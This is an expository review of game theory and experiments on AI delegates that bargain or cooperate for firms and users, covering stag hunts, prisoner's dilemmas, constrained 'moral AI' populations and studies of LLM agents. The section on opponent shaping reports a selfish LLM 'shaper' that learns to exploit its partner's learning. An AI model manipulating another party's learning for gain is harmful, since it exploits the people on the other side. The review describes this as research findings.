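The preference that survives can be spiteful. When the two games were equally common, agents developed a positive weight on the other side's payoff, but when 90% of games had a negative k, total payoffs were again close to their lowest. In another simulation, one game had strong substitutes (k = −0.75) and the other had weak complements (k = 0.05). Even a small share of the first game made the population spiteful. A firm that uses the same delegate with partners and competitors could therefore end up with one that is too harsh towards its partners.

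A penalty for complexity also weakens the more optimistic *secret handshake* argument. If preferences are visible and can take any form, a new type of agent could treat existing agents exactly as they treat each other, while cooperating fully with its own kind. It would do as well as the existing population in most encounters and better in the rest, so no inefficient outcome could be stable. But this type is more complex than an agent with a fixed action, because it has to treat different opponents differently. With the complexity penalty, it can no longer invade a population that always plays the base-game equilibrium.

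DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, might develop preferences about each other's payoffs. Such training often penalises complexity, and neural networks seem to be biased towards simple functions even without a penalty. But their simulations do not include trained neural networks, and their argument still requires agents to know each other's preferences.

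### One generous learner in a stag hunt

In an assurance game, a generous delegate can also help its principal by leading a learning partner to the better equilibrium. This is the main result of Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, an early machine-learning study of the problem. They define a *generalised stag hunt* as an assurance game in which T ≥ P, so the other side's cooperation never leaves a defector worse off.

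A prosocial agent in their model values (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. At w = 0.5 it counts both equally, as a delegate with α = 1 does in Bester and Güth's model. Its tipping share is

p* = ((P − S) − w(T − S))/((R − T) + (P − S)).

The larger w is, the less confident a delegate needs to be that its partner will cooperate in order to cooperate itself. For the partner manufacturers, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the tipping share is one half for a selfish delegate, one quarter at w = 0.25 and zero at w = 0.5.

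Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's w enlarges cooperation's basin of attraction. If one agent's w is high enough, learning leads only to cooperation, even if the other agent is completely selfish. The prosocial agent keeps cooperating, and once its partner expects this, the partner's best reply is to cooperate too, because R > T. The prosocial agent's principal may lose money while the partner is learning, but afterwards it earns 3 per round instead of 1.

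To guarantee cooperation, w must reach (P − S)/(T − S). This threshold is one half for the partner manufacturers, but it rises to 1 if T = P, as when a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. An agent would then have to ignore its own payoff entirely, and counting both payoffs equally would only halve its tipping share.

The first experiment used payoffs of this kind, with 2 for a shared stag and 1 for foraging, and varied the loss from hunting alone. Pairs of selfish learners often failed to cooperate when that loss was large. Making one agent prosocial (w = 0.5) helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee success.

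Results were less encouraging in groups of five. In a star network, where the four outer agents played only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial made the whole group much more likely to hunt the stag. When everyone played with everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Each of the others had only one reliable partner out of four, which is too few if the tipping share is one half.

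In a minimum-effort game, also called a weak-link game, agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial and the project was very valuable. Concern for others helps little here because an agent that works harder than the least active member lowers its own payoff without benefiting anyone.

The researchers also trained pairs of neural networks on games with many moves. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. Having one prosocial agent helped, because a partner moving at random could easily find mature plants and learn the value of waiting. It helped much less in a grid version of the stag hunt, where both agents had to step on the stag at the same moment to catch it. Random exploration rarely produced this, so even a prosocial agent often learned to avoid the stag. One prosocial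 agent also improved coordination in a version of Pong that rewarded both players for keeping the ball in play.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, and that a selfish agent does better against a partner that doesn't adapt enough. A firm would therefore need to know that it was in an assurance game, with a partner that can learn, before relying on a prosocial agent.

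### Later experiments with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found that a selfish agent can also lead its partner to the better outcome. They trained pairs of agents based on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games. In the stag hunt, 90% of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hares, and payoffs averaged 1.30 per round. They then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which maximises only its own reward but updates its strategy only after seeing its partner learn over several episodes. Both agents now learned to hunt the stag and earned about 3.96 each.

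In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same method led the shaper to exploit its partner. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, less than the 1 the partner would have earned under mutual defection. A self-serving delegate that can influence how others learn may therefore be a good partner in one game and a dangerous one in the other.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected, as Peysakhovich and Lerer's warning would suggest. When they instead raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, every run reached mutual cooperation, and the partner, whose payoffs hadn't changed, earned 2.86 per round. For a principal in a prisoner's dilemma, a delegate that values mutual cooperation may therefore be safer than one that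 values whatever the other side gains.

Training agents on a shared reward doesn't necessarily make them more willing to cooperate in new situations. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams whose members all received credit for the team's result. At several points during training, they tested it in a three-round stag hunt with eight agents, where a round succeeded only if at least six chose the stag. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

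The agents did not seem to have become more selfish, since their reasoning mentioned self-interest no more often than before. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, however, rose from 84% to at least 96%. One agent argued that only four had hunted the stag in the previous round, so six were unlikely to do so next. The training changed many things about the model, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. But the agents' reasoning suggests the same difficulty as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's larger groups, where one agent's concern for the others gives those others little reason to expect enough of the group to cooperate.

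## Populations in which some principals prefer mutual cooperation

The same material payoffs can be a prisoner's dilemma for one principal and an assurance game for another. Suppose one manufacturer cares only about money, while another also values fair dealing for its own sake. Both face the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but to the second firm mutual cooperation is worth an extra amount, b. With b = 3, they value the four outcomes as follows:

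| Own move and the other side's move | Value to a selfish principal | Value to a principal who prefers mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 |

Defection is strictly dominant for the selfish principal. The other principal has no dominant choice, because R + b > T: it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Such a principal is a *conditional cooperator*. Its tipping share is

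(P − S)/((R + b − T) + (P − S)),

which is one half in this example. The share is very sensitive to b. At b = 2.1 a conditional cooperator would have to be 91% sure of the other side, and at b = 6 only 20% sure.

A conditional cooperator would defect if it knew it was facing a selfish principal. Usually it cannot tell, so it has to decide based on how common each kind of principal is.

### A market with a cooperation-only AI

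Ao and Wu study a large population in which a share x are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish. Each interaction happens once, in this order:

1. Chance pairs two principals. Each knows x but not the other's type.
2. Both choose an AI at the same time, at no cost. The "moral" AI can only cooperate. The unconstrained AI can do either, and does what its principal wants.
3. Each principal sees which AI the other has chosen.
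4. The two AIs make their moves at the same time.

Without the moral AI, selfish principals would always defect, so the chance of meeting a cooperator could not exceed x. When x is below one half, that chance is too low for conditional cooperators to cooperate, so everybody defects and earns 1, even in a population with 40% conditional cooperators. When x is above one half, cooperation among the conditional cooperators is an equilibrium, but so is universal defection.

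The moral AI makes cooperation possible at lower shares because it changes how some opponents respond. A conditional cooperator that sees the other side's AI cannot defect will get 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates. It still defects against another unconstrained AI.

When x = 0.4, a conditional cooperator with a moral AI gets cooperation from every other conditional cooperator and is exploited by every selfish principal, so the moral AI is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to it on average. The value of an unconstrained AI depends on how many others have adopted the moral one. If none have, an unconstrained AI is worth 1, because everyone who has one defects. If all the other conditional cooperators have, it is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A conditional cooperator therefore prefers the moral AI when few others have it, but does better without it when all the other conditional cooperators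 have it.

In equilibrium, the moral AI and the unconstrained one are worth the same to a conditional cooperator. When x = 0.4 and a share a of conditional cooperators adopts the moral AI, an unconstrained one is worth 1 + 5 × 0.4a to them, which equals the moral AI's 2.4 when a = 0.7. So 70% of conditional cooperators, or 28% of all principals, use the moral AI. Selfish principals never use it, and here they would earn 1.2 with it and 2.12 without it.

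Adoption falls to zero when x reaches

(P − S)/(R + b − S),

which is one sixth in the example. The moral AI thus lowers the share of conditional cooperators needed for some cooperation from one half to one sixth. The temptation payoff, T, does not appear in this formula, because a principal with a moral AI can never collect it. As b falls towards 2, the least at which anyone still prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, the threshold without the moral AI rises towards 1, but the threshold with it rises only to one fifth. The constraint is most useful when people's preference for cooperation barely outweighs the temptation.

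Among the conditional cooperators, the choice of AI is more like a game of chicken than an assurance game. Two of them can cooperate only if at least one is visibly committed, but whoever is committed also risks meeting a selfish principal, so each would rather let the other commit.

### Why success reduces demand

Ao and Wu then let the population change, assuming that whichever type earns more money gradually becomes more common and that principals play an equilibrium at every step. The extra value b doesn't count as earnings, since it is a preference and not a payment. The table gives average earnings at four population shares.

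| Share of conditional cooperators | Of these, use the moral AI | A conditional cooperator earns | A selfish principal earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40%, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish principals gain far more because they earn 5 against every moral AI they meet, so they become more common. As x falls, a moral AI meets fewer principals who cooperate with it and more who exploit it, so fewer conditional cooperators want one. The process stops only when x approaches one sixth, where adoption reaches zero and everyone defects.

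Without the moral AI, a population that started with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, with everybody earning 1. With it, members cooperate for a time and then go back to earning 1, but by then only one sixth of them are willing to cooperate. This decline could matter later, because an institution that needs a third of principals to be conditional cooperators would no longer work.

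If conditional cooperators start as more than half of the population, their share can fall even without AI, because those who cooperate earn less than those who exploit them. Without AI, the decline stops at one half, when cooperation ceases, but with the moral AI it continues down to one sixth.

Constrained AI loses in this model, as Hendrycks predicts, but for a different reason. The people who choose the constraint are better off with it by their own preferences. At x = 0.4, they value their outcome at 2.4 with the constraint and 1 without it. The constraint disappears because the people who choose it disappear from the population.

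### A constraint that is hard to see or sometimes fails

Two of Ao and Wu's three extensions change where the decline stops without preventing it. In one of them, each principal sees the other's AI only with probability ρ (rho). A moral AI that goes unseen still has to cooperate but persuades nobody, so fewer people want it. The cutoff for adoption rises to

(P − S)/(ρ(R + b − S)).

With the example's payoffs, that is 21% if ρ is 0.8 and 33% if ρ is 0.5. (The formula requires ρ to be above one third here.) The decline stops earlier because poor visibility reduces demand for the moral AI, which leaves fewer of its users to exploit. Better disclosure sustains cooperation at lower shares of conditional cooperators, but it also lets the losses continue for longer.

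In the other extension, the constraint fails with a small probability ε, leaving the principal free to defect. Opponents know the failure rate but cannot see whether the constraint has failed this time. Conditional cooperators prefer this constraint to a fully reliable one, provided that failures are rare enough for others still to trust it. They keep nearly all the cooperation that the constraint brings them, and can occasionally defect on someone who trusted it. With a failure rate of 20%, the cutoff falls from one sixth to one seventh, so the moral AI lasts longer and the share of conditional cooperators ends up even lower.

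In both cases selfish principals can go on meeting moral AIs and exploiting them.

### The right to refuse

The third extension removes that opportunity by letting either principal decline the deal after seeing the other's AI. If either declines, both get an outside payoff o, which is below R. Suppose o is also above S, because if it were below S, even being exploited would be better, so nobody would decline.

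There is now an equilibrium in which everyone, selfish or not, chooses the moral AI, declines to deal with anyone who hasn't, and earns 3. A selfish principal who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners and get o. Since both types earn the same, conditional cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. The equilibrium exists however rare they are, because it does not depend on b.

For selfish principals, refusal has turned the choice of AI into an assurance game. Suppose o = 0.5 and principals with a moral AI always refuse those with an unconstrained one. The payoffs from the choice of AI are then:

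| | Other principal picks the moral AI | Other principal picks the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks the moral AI** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Picks the unconstrained AI** | 0.5 | 1 |

The tipping share is one sixth. If the payoff from walking away were 2 instead, two principals with unconstrained AIs would also walk away from each other, and choosing the moral AI would be weakly dominant.

But the refusals assumed in these tables may not happen. With o = 0.5 and x above one sixth, the original pattern of partial adoption and exploitation is still an equilibrium. Conditional cooperators with a moral AI accept unconstrained opponents because some of those opponents are conditional cooperators who will respond well. Accepting is worth 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for refusing.

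Refusing can also go wrong when only some principals have the moral AI. When conditional cooperators make up between 8% and 17% of principals, there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the moral AI and decline everyone else, while the selfish principals deal with each other. At 10%, the conditional cooperators walk away from nine matches in ten and earn 0.75 on average, while the selfish principals earn 0.95. In the model without refusal, selection would already have stopped at these shares.

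Ao and Wu show that selfish principals earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, because they can copy any choice of AI and any pattern of refusals, then defect whenever their AI allows it. Refusal can remove their advantage, but whether it does depends on which equilibrium the population reaches, which the model does not predict.

Other research suggests that the right to leave helps little unless people know whom to leave. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) studies a one-off prisoner's dilemma with exit as a third option. It reports that when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the only stable outcome is for all to exit. Cooperation survived in some cases when players were arranged on a grid and met only their neighbours. In group games, exit can instead produce a cycle. According to *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation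 in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), defectors displace cooperators, people then stay out because there are too many defectors, and cooperation returns once most have left.

A promise that can be broken does not supply the missing information. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players make a non-binding joint commitment before deciding whether to cooperate, defect or exit. The right to exit made players slightly more willing to commit, but once commitment had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero and exit was widespread. Ao and Wu's moral AI does better because its commitment cannot be broken. If it could be, a selfish principal could adopt the label, gain entry and defect, and their first equilibrium would fail.

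### When principals can look for a partner

In Ao and Wu's model, a principal who declines a deal goes without one, because there is no second match. In many markets, the principal would look for another partner, and conditional cooperators would then meet each other more often than by chance.

Protecting the conditional cooperators takes a fair amount of matching between principals of the same type. Suppose x is 0.4, every conditional cooperator uses a moral AI, and each principal meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. With r = 0, the conditional cooperators earn 1.2 and the selfish principals earn 2.6. The two types earn the same when r is about 0.41. Above that, the conditional cooperators earn more and would become more common.

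In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), such sorting arises from people's own choices. A set of matches in the model is stable only if no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. When everyone's type is visible, two kinds of preference do at least as well as any rival. People with the first kind put efficient play first and their own payoff second. People with the second, which Wang and Wu call *parochial*, value only dealings with others who share it, and in those they try to maximise the joint payoff.

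When types are hidden, the parochial type still does as well as any rival, but the other type can fall behind. Someone who proposes a fair and efficient deal to a stranger has to worry about who else might accept it. This worry does not deter a parochial person from leaving a bad match to look for their own type, because they get nothing from outsiders however those outsiders behave.

A principal could have its delegate deal only with delegates of the same type. However, the theory assumes that people can look for a new partner without reducing their payoff, and that they hold correct beliefs about who uses each public label. The delegate would also turn away cooperative delegates of every other type, so it would achieve cooperation only within its group, not across the market.

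Institutions can help separate conditional cooperators from others. Holdahl and Wu (2026), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, study schemes in which conditional cooperators choose to pay for entry to a zone, or for a label, and others do not. They find that such a scheme can help conditional cooperators prevail.

### If the constrained AI could discriminate

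The decline depends most on the assumption that the moral AI cooperates with everybody. Principals in the model can choose an AI that never defects or one with no commitment to cooperate, but not one whose cooperation depends on what the other side does.

Suppose principals could also choose an AI that must cooperate with others of its own type and must defect against unconstrained ones. The model already assumes that everyone can see which AI the other side has. If nobody used the unconditional moral AI, the conditional one would be weakly dominant even for a selfish principal, as the flexible lawyer is in the divorcing couple's dilemma. Both types of principal could adopt it, and neither would earn more than the other.

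The moral AI's decline therefore counts against unconditional cooperation more than against constraints in general. Refusing to deal with an unconstrained AI works for the same reason, since it also withholds cooperation. As with the lawyers, this fails if a self-serving delegate can pass as a conditional cooperator often enough.

Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, compare a "Samaritan" AI, which helps everybody, with a "Discriminatory" AI, which helps only those who cooperate, and find that either can be better for cooperation. These agents are extra players in the population, not anyone's delegates. Human-like players meet them and each other in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and may copy the role model's behaviour.

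The result depends on how strongly payoffs influence copying, called the *intensity of selection*. At an intensity of 0.1, a player has a 52% chance of copying a role model who earns 1 more than it does. At an intensity of 1, the chance is 73%. Samaritans produced more cooperation than Discriminatory AIs when the intensity was low, and less when it was high.

In the equations of the preprint *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), Samaritans make defection more profitable, because a defector earns 5 against each of them while a cooperator earns 3. They spread cooperation only when people copy them despite their lower earnings. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a very large population, Samaritans bring everyone to cooperate if they make up more than about 18% of the population at a selection intensity of 0.1, or more than 86% at an intensity of 1.

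Discriminatory AIs instead influence people's choices through payoffs. A cooperator gets 3 from each of these AIs and a defector gets 1. With the same numbers, cooperating is the better choice for everyone if the AIs make up more than half the population, and for no one if they make up less than a third. In between, some people cooperate and others defect. The preprint assumes that the AIs detect people's intentions perfectly. Less accurate AIs would have to be more common to have the same effect.

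Zimmaro and colleagues also find that if people can tell AIs from humans, cooperation increases when people ignore how much the AIs earn. This fits the Samaritans' role as examples, because Samaritans earn little and people who considered those earnings would not imitate them.

The two papers' findings about unconditional cooperation are therefore compatible. Zimmaro and colleagues fix the number of Samaritans, and no principal loses anything when one is exploited, whereas Ao and Wu's moral AIs exist only as long as principals are willing to accept that loss. Ao and Wu's model describes firms choosing delegates more accurately. Firms that copy their most profitable rivals are also closer to the high-intensity case, in which discriminating agents do better.

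Models of this kind give conflicting results on whether unconditional cooperators help. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) cite some models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, and another in which people became less cooperative when the artificial agents around them were cooperative enough. They warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting those systems may become normal.

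### Whether preferences follow money

The decline also requires that people who earn less money become rarer or change what they want. Among individuals, that would probably take a long time. A person who values fair dealing may accept lower earnings for decades, and Ao and Wu treat preferences as changing much more slowly than behaviour. The share of conditional cooperators may hardly change over the few years in which a generation of AI agents is in use. If so, the level of adoption at the current share is the more relevant result. Among firms, the process could be faster, because owners who accept lower profits can lose market share or sell to owners who do not.

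The model also assumes that a conditional cooperator gains the full b even if its opponent's AI was unable to defect. Some people might feel less loyalty to a machine that had no choice. If b fell from 3 to 1.5 in such cases, a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI would value cooperating with a moral AI at 4.5 and exploiting it at 5. It would therefore defect, and the moral AI would lose its only advantage. Consistent with this possibility, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with other people, but not with agents designed to be simply cooperative.

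It also matters whether b is only a preference. A firm may value mutual cooperation because its owners dislike cheating, or because customers pay more to a firm known for fair dealing. In the second case, b is money and belongs in R. If every firm earned 6 from mutual cooperation and 5 from exploiting a cooperator, they would all be in an assurance game, and selection would not work against cooperative firms in a market where most others cooperate.

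## Telling the two games apart from what people and models do

A market in which every principal has a self-serving delegate fits both games, because the principals' choices show only that P > S. More years of data from that market wouldn't show whether T > R, because nobody in it faces a cooperative delegate.

Universal cooperation is more informative. If principals understand their payoffs, know that all the others have cooperative delegates, and still keep their own cooperative delegates, they must value R at least as much as T.

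In a market full of self-serving delegates, we can tell the two games apart by finding out what a principal would choose if it were sure that the others had chosen cooperative delegates. Simply asking is unreliable, because a firm loses nothing by saying it would gladly use an honest agent if its rivals did, and saying so makes it look good. Experimenters deal with this by making people's earnings depend on their answers.

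### Answers that depend on what others do

One method is to ask people what they would do for every possible choice by the others, and pay some of them according to their answers. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) used this method in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Groups of four played two games. In the public goods game, each person had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member. In the weakest-link game, each person could put up to 20 hours into a joint project, which paid every member 1.6 for each hour of the lowest contribution.

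If people can give only everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| | Public goods game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| T: gives 0 when the other three give 20 | 44 | 20 |
| R: gives 20 when the other three give 20 | 32 | 32 |
| P: gives 0 when the other three give 0 | 20 | 20 |
| S: gives 20 when the other three give 0 | 8 | 0 |

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma and the weakest-link game is an assurance game, though the payoff for full cooperation is the same in both, as is the payoff when nobody cooperates. In the weakest-link game, giving 20 has a higher expected payoff than giving 0 only if the chance that all three others give 20 is above 62.5%. If they choose independently, each must be about 86% likely to do so.

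Participants first chose an amount without knowing what the others would give. When nobody in the group was allowed to use AI, they gave an average of 9.53 tokens in the public goods game and 12.62 hours in the weakest-link game. When other members might be using AI, the weakest-link average fell to 10.4 hours. Someone who saw only that people gave about 10 out of 20 could not have told which game they were playing.

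The conditional answers separate the games much better. In the public goods game, giving nothing to the common pot earns a participant the most money however much the others give. In the groups without AI, 12% of participants gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, while 73% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma for a minority and closer to an assurance game for most. In the weakest-link game, where matching the others is also the profitable choice, 85% gave more when the lowest contribution was higher.

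The 73% probably overstates how many people would match full cooperation. It includes anyone whose contributions rose reliably with those of the others. Someone who always gave half as much as the rest would count, but would give only half when the rest gave everything.

Atella-Suri and Kube asked about people's own contributions, not about delegates. The same method could show which delegate a firm would choose for each possible number of cooperative delegates on the other side. That would directly show whether the choice is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but none of the delegation experiments described below measured it.

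### Second movers and changed beliefs

Another method is to let one person move after seeing that the other has cooperated. The second person then doesn't have to guess what the first chose, and defects only if they value exploiting a cooperator more than cooperating with one.

An experiment with 2,905 players in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) included a situation of this kind. In its trust game, a sender could pass on 2 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver decided how much of the 6 to return. Receivers would have earned most by returning nothing, but on average they returned 2.55 to a sender who had trusted them. Many people evidently prefer to reward cooperation they are sure of, although the average doesn't show how many returned nothing. When ChatGPT had decided to trust on the sender's behalf,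 receivers returned 2.35 on average, even though the money still went to a person.

A trust game tests only the receiver's temptation to exploit the other player, because the sender has no opportunity to do so. A sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one principal picks a delegate after seeing the other's choice, would be a closer test.

Researchers can also change what people expect of others while leaving the payoffs alone. This should make no difference if defecting is dominant, but in an assurance game people should cooperate less when they expect less cooperation from others. Dvorak and colleagues had the same participants play a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, once with a human counterpart and once with a counterpart whose decision ChatGPT made.

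| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 8, 5, 3, 1 | 5, 8, 4, 1 |
| Cooperated when a person decided | 57% | 77% |
| Cooperated when ChatGPT decided for a person | 49% | 70% |

Participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, so we would expect them to cooperate less with it in the stag hunt. Cooperation fell by about as much in the prisoner's dilemma, where beliefs about what the other side will do shouldn't matter to anyone who cares only about money. This suggests some participants weren't treating defection as dominant. But participants also reported caring less about equality when an AI made the other side's decision, so cooperation could have fallen because they cared less about the other person rather than because they expected less cooperation from the AI.

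Participants' pessimism was mistaken in the prisoner's dilemma, where the early-2023 version of ChatGPT in the experiment always cooperated. If they had known this, their choices would have come close to distinguishing the two games, because they would have been choosing against a player they knew would cooperate.

Atella-Suri and Kube also asked participants what they expected others to give, so their data help separate the two explanations. The table compares groups in which nobody could use AI with groups in which the participant could not, but others might.

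| | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: own contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Public goods: expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Weakest link: own effort | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Weakest link: expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |

In the weakest-link game, people's own effort and the effort they expected of others fell by similar amounts, as they would in an assurance game whose players had become more pessimistic. In the public goods game, contributions fell by more than 2 tokens while expectations hardly moved. But people's sense of the norm changed, with the contribution they thought others would consider appropriate falling from 8.64 to 6.61. So when mentioning AI changes behaviour in an experiment, it may have changed more than people's expectations of what others will do.

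Effort in the weakest-link game fell by 18%, although the researchers had predicted a rise because people with AI advice might recognise that everyone does best by giving 20. The mere possibility that others are using AI may therefore make the better outcome of an assurance game harder to reach. It doesn't seem to have turned people into free-riders, since 13% never gave anything in the public goods game, against 12% without AI. But those who did respond to others' contributions did so less strongly.

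### What people choose when they delegate

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a real choice of delegate. Ninety people, in groups of six, each picked one of five simple programs to play for them. Every player started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it all.

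Three of the programs gave the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" gave only if the other five had given 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program gave only if they had given 10 or more. Participants saw each program labelled with a neutral letter, with a description of what it did. They most often chose the program that always gave 2 and the compensator. Compared with a model of how people play the game themselves, they chose the program that always gave 0 less often. 87% of the groups reached the target, compared with 66.7% of groups in which people made their own decisions.

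With delegation, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 without it. If delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour more than one time in five. Groups whose participants set their program's rules themselves succeeded at a similar rate, but there were only eight of them.

Participants didn't all choose the most selfish delegate, but this game often gives even a selfish principal a reason to cooperate. Suppose the other five players have chosen the program that always gives 2. A sixth player who chooses the same program brings the fund to exactly 120 and keeps 20. A sixth player who chooses the program that never gives leaves the fund at 100 and keeps 40 only one time in ten, which is worth 4 on average. If the other five never give, always giving 2 is worth 2 on average and never giving is worth 4. The choice between these two programs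 is therefore an assurance game, with R = 20, T = 4, P = 4 and S = 2.

This changes if others give more than their share. If one of the other five always gives 4, the fund reaches 120 without the sixth player, who can then keep all 40 by giving nothing. Participants in this experiment could therefore have cooperated because they cared about the group, or because they selfishly calculated that their contribution would be needed. In a questionnaire, most participants said they wanted the group to succeed, but people with either motive would say this. Telling participants which programs the other five had chosen, before they picked their own, would have distinguished the two motives.

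In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, some participants could choose to let ChatGPT play for them. They delegated 38% of decisions when the other side would know about it and 42% when it wouldn't. Delegation was rarest in the stag hunt, at 24% and 29% respectively. The researchers suggest that people found cooperation attractive there and didn't want to risk an AI that might not cooperate. If so, they protected cooperation by making the decision themselves, and the low rate of delegation doesn't show which kind of delegate they would have wanted.

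Some participants could also personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism. They answered before they knew the rules of the games, so they were describing their character rather than choosing a strategy. Personalising the AI did not change how often people delegated or how others responded to it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much control people gave up. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the chips differently. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could act alone. All three ran on the same model, and players could ignore them on any turn.

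For a future game, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise a group's total earnings. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, had captured 53.7% of the possible gains from trade, and groups with access to a delegate captured about 8 percentage points more. The evidence is weak, because this increase is no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons.

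The experiment doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, because participants had only one kind of delegate to choose. The other players also couldn't see who was using AI, so they couldn't respond to that choice. But the result is a reason to be careful about inferring payoffs from choices. Many participants who preferred the adviser, or no AI at all, said they wanted to stay in control or didn't trust the AI. If principals pick delegates for such reasons, most of them could end up with hard bargainers, or with honest agents, even if that choice is no one's best reply.

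The trades also give some reason to think a delegate can gain without another player losing. Offers from the AI created more joint value than offers people made themselves, and Zhu and colleagues report that players who weren't using the delegate also earned more when others did. Both sides must agree to every trade in this game, which limits how far a delegate can exploit anyone.

### What happens when users switch models

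Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test with AI models in *CoopEval*. They told six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points. The models played every possible match-up in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers then treated the results as a game in which each user picks a model. They started with equal numbers of users for all six models and simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more points gained users from those that earned fewer.

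They did this for the plain games and for versions with a mechanism that can support cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, a mediator that can play for those who delegate to it, or a contract that attaches payments to moves. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | Equal numbers of users | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
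| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected almost all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated often, and users abandoned it. By itself, this result establishes only part of the dominance argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o would have earned 0.47 against the final population, in which everyone else earned about 1. That confirms P > S. There was no population of reliably cooperative models, so the experiment could not measure what a user would gain by defecting against one. T > R holds here because the researchers wrote those payoffs into the game.

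The versions with a mechanism come closer to showing whether a user surrounded by cooperators could gain by switching models, because the population ends up cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues report what each model would earn against that final population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the final population earned an average of 1.98 per round. None of the six models would earn more against it, and the least successful would earn 1.80. With mediation, the population earned 2.00, and GPT-4o would earn only 1.14. Among these six models, then, switching to an uncooperative one would not have earned a user more than staying with a cooperative one.

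The models had selfish instructions throughout. When they explained their decisions under the mechanisms, they most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium play. This is good evidence that a delegate with a self-serving objective can cooperate when the game rewards cooperation. It doesn't rule out that a firm could earn more by writing special instructions or training a model to look for weaknesses in the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave such purpose-built agents to later work.

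They also tested a stag hunt, where the trend was the opposite. Without any mechanism, the average payoff rose from 3.67 to 5.00 as users switched models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average started higher, between 4.33 and 4.79, but it also ended at 5.00 in every case. This population therefore reached the good outcome of the stag hunt without the mechanisms that made the difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

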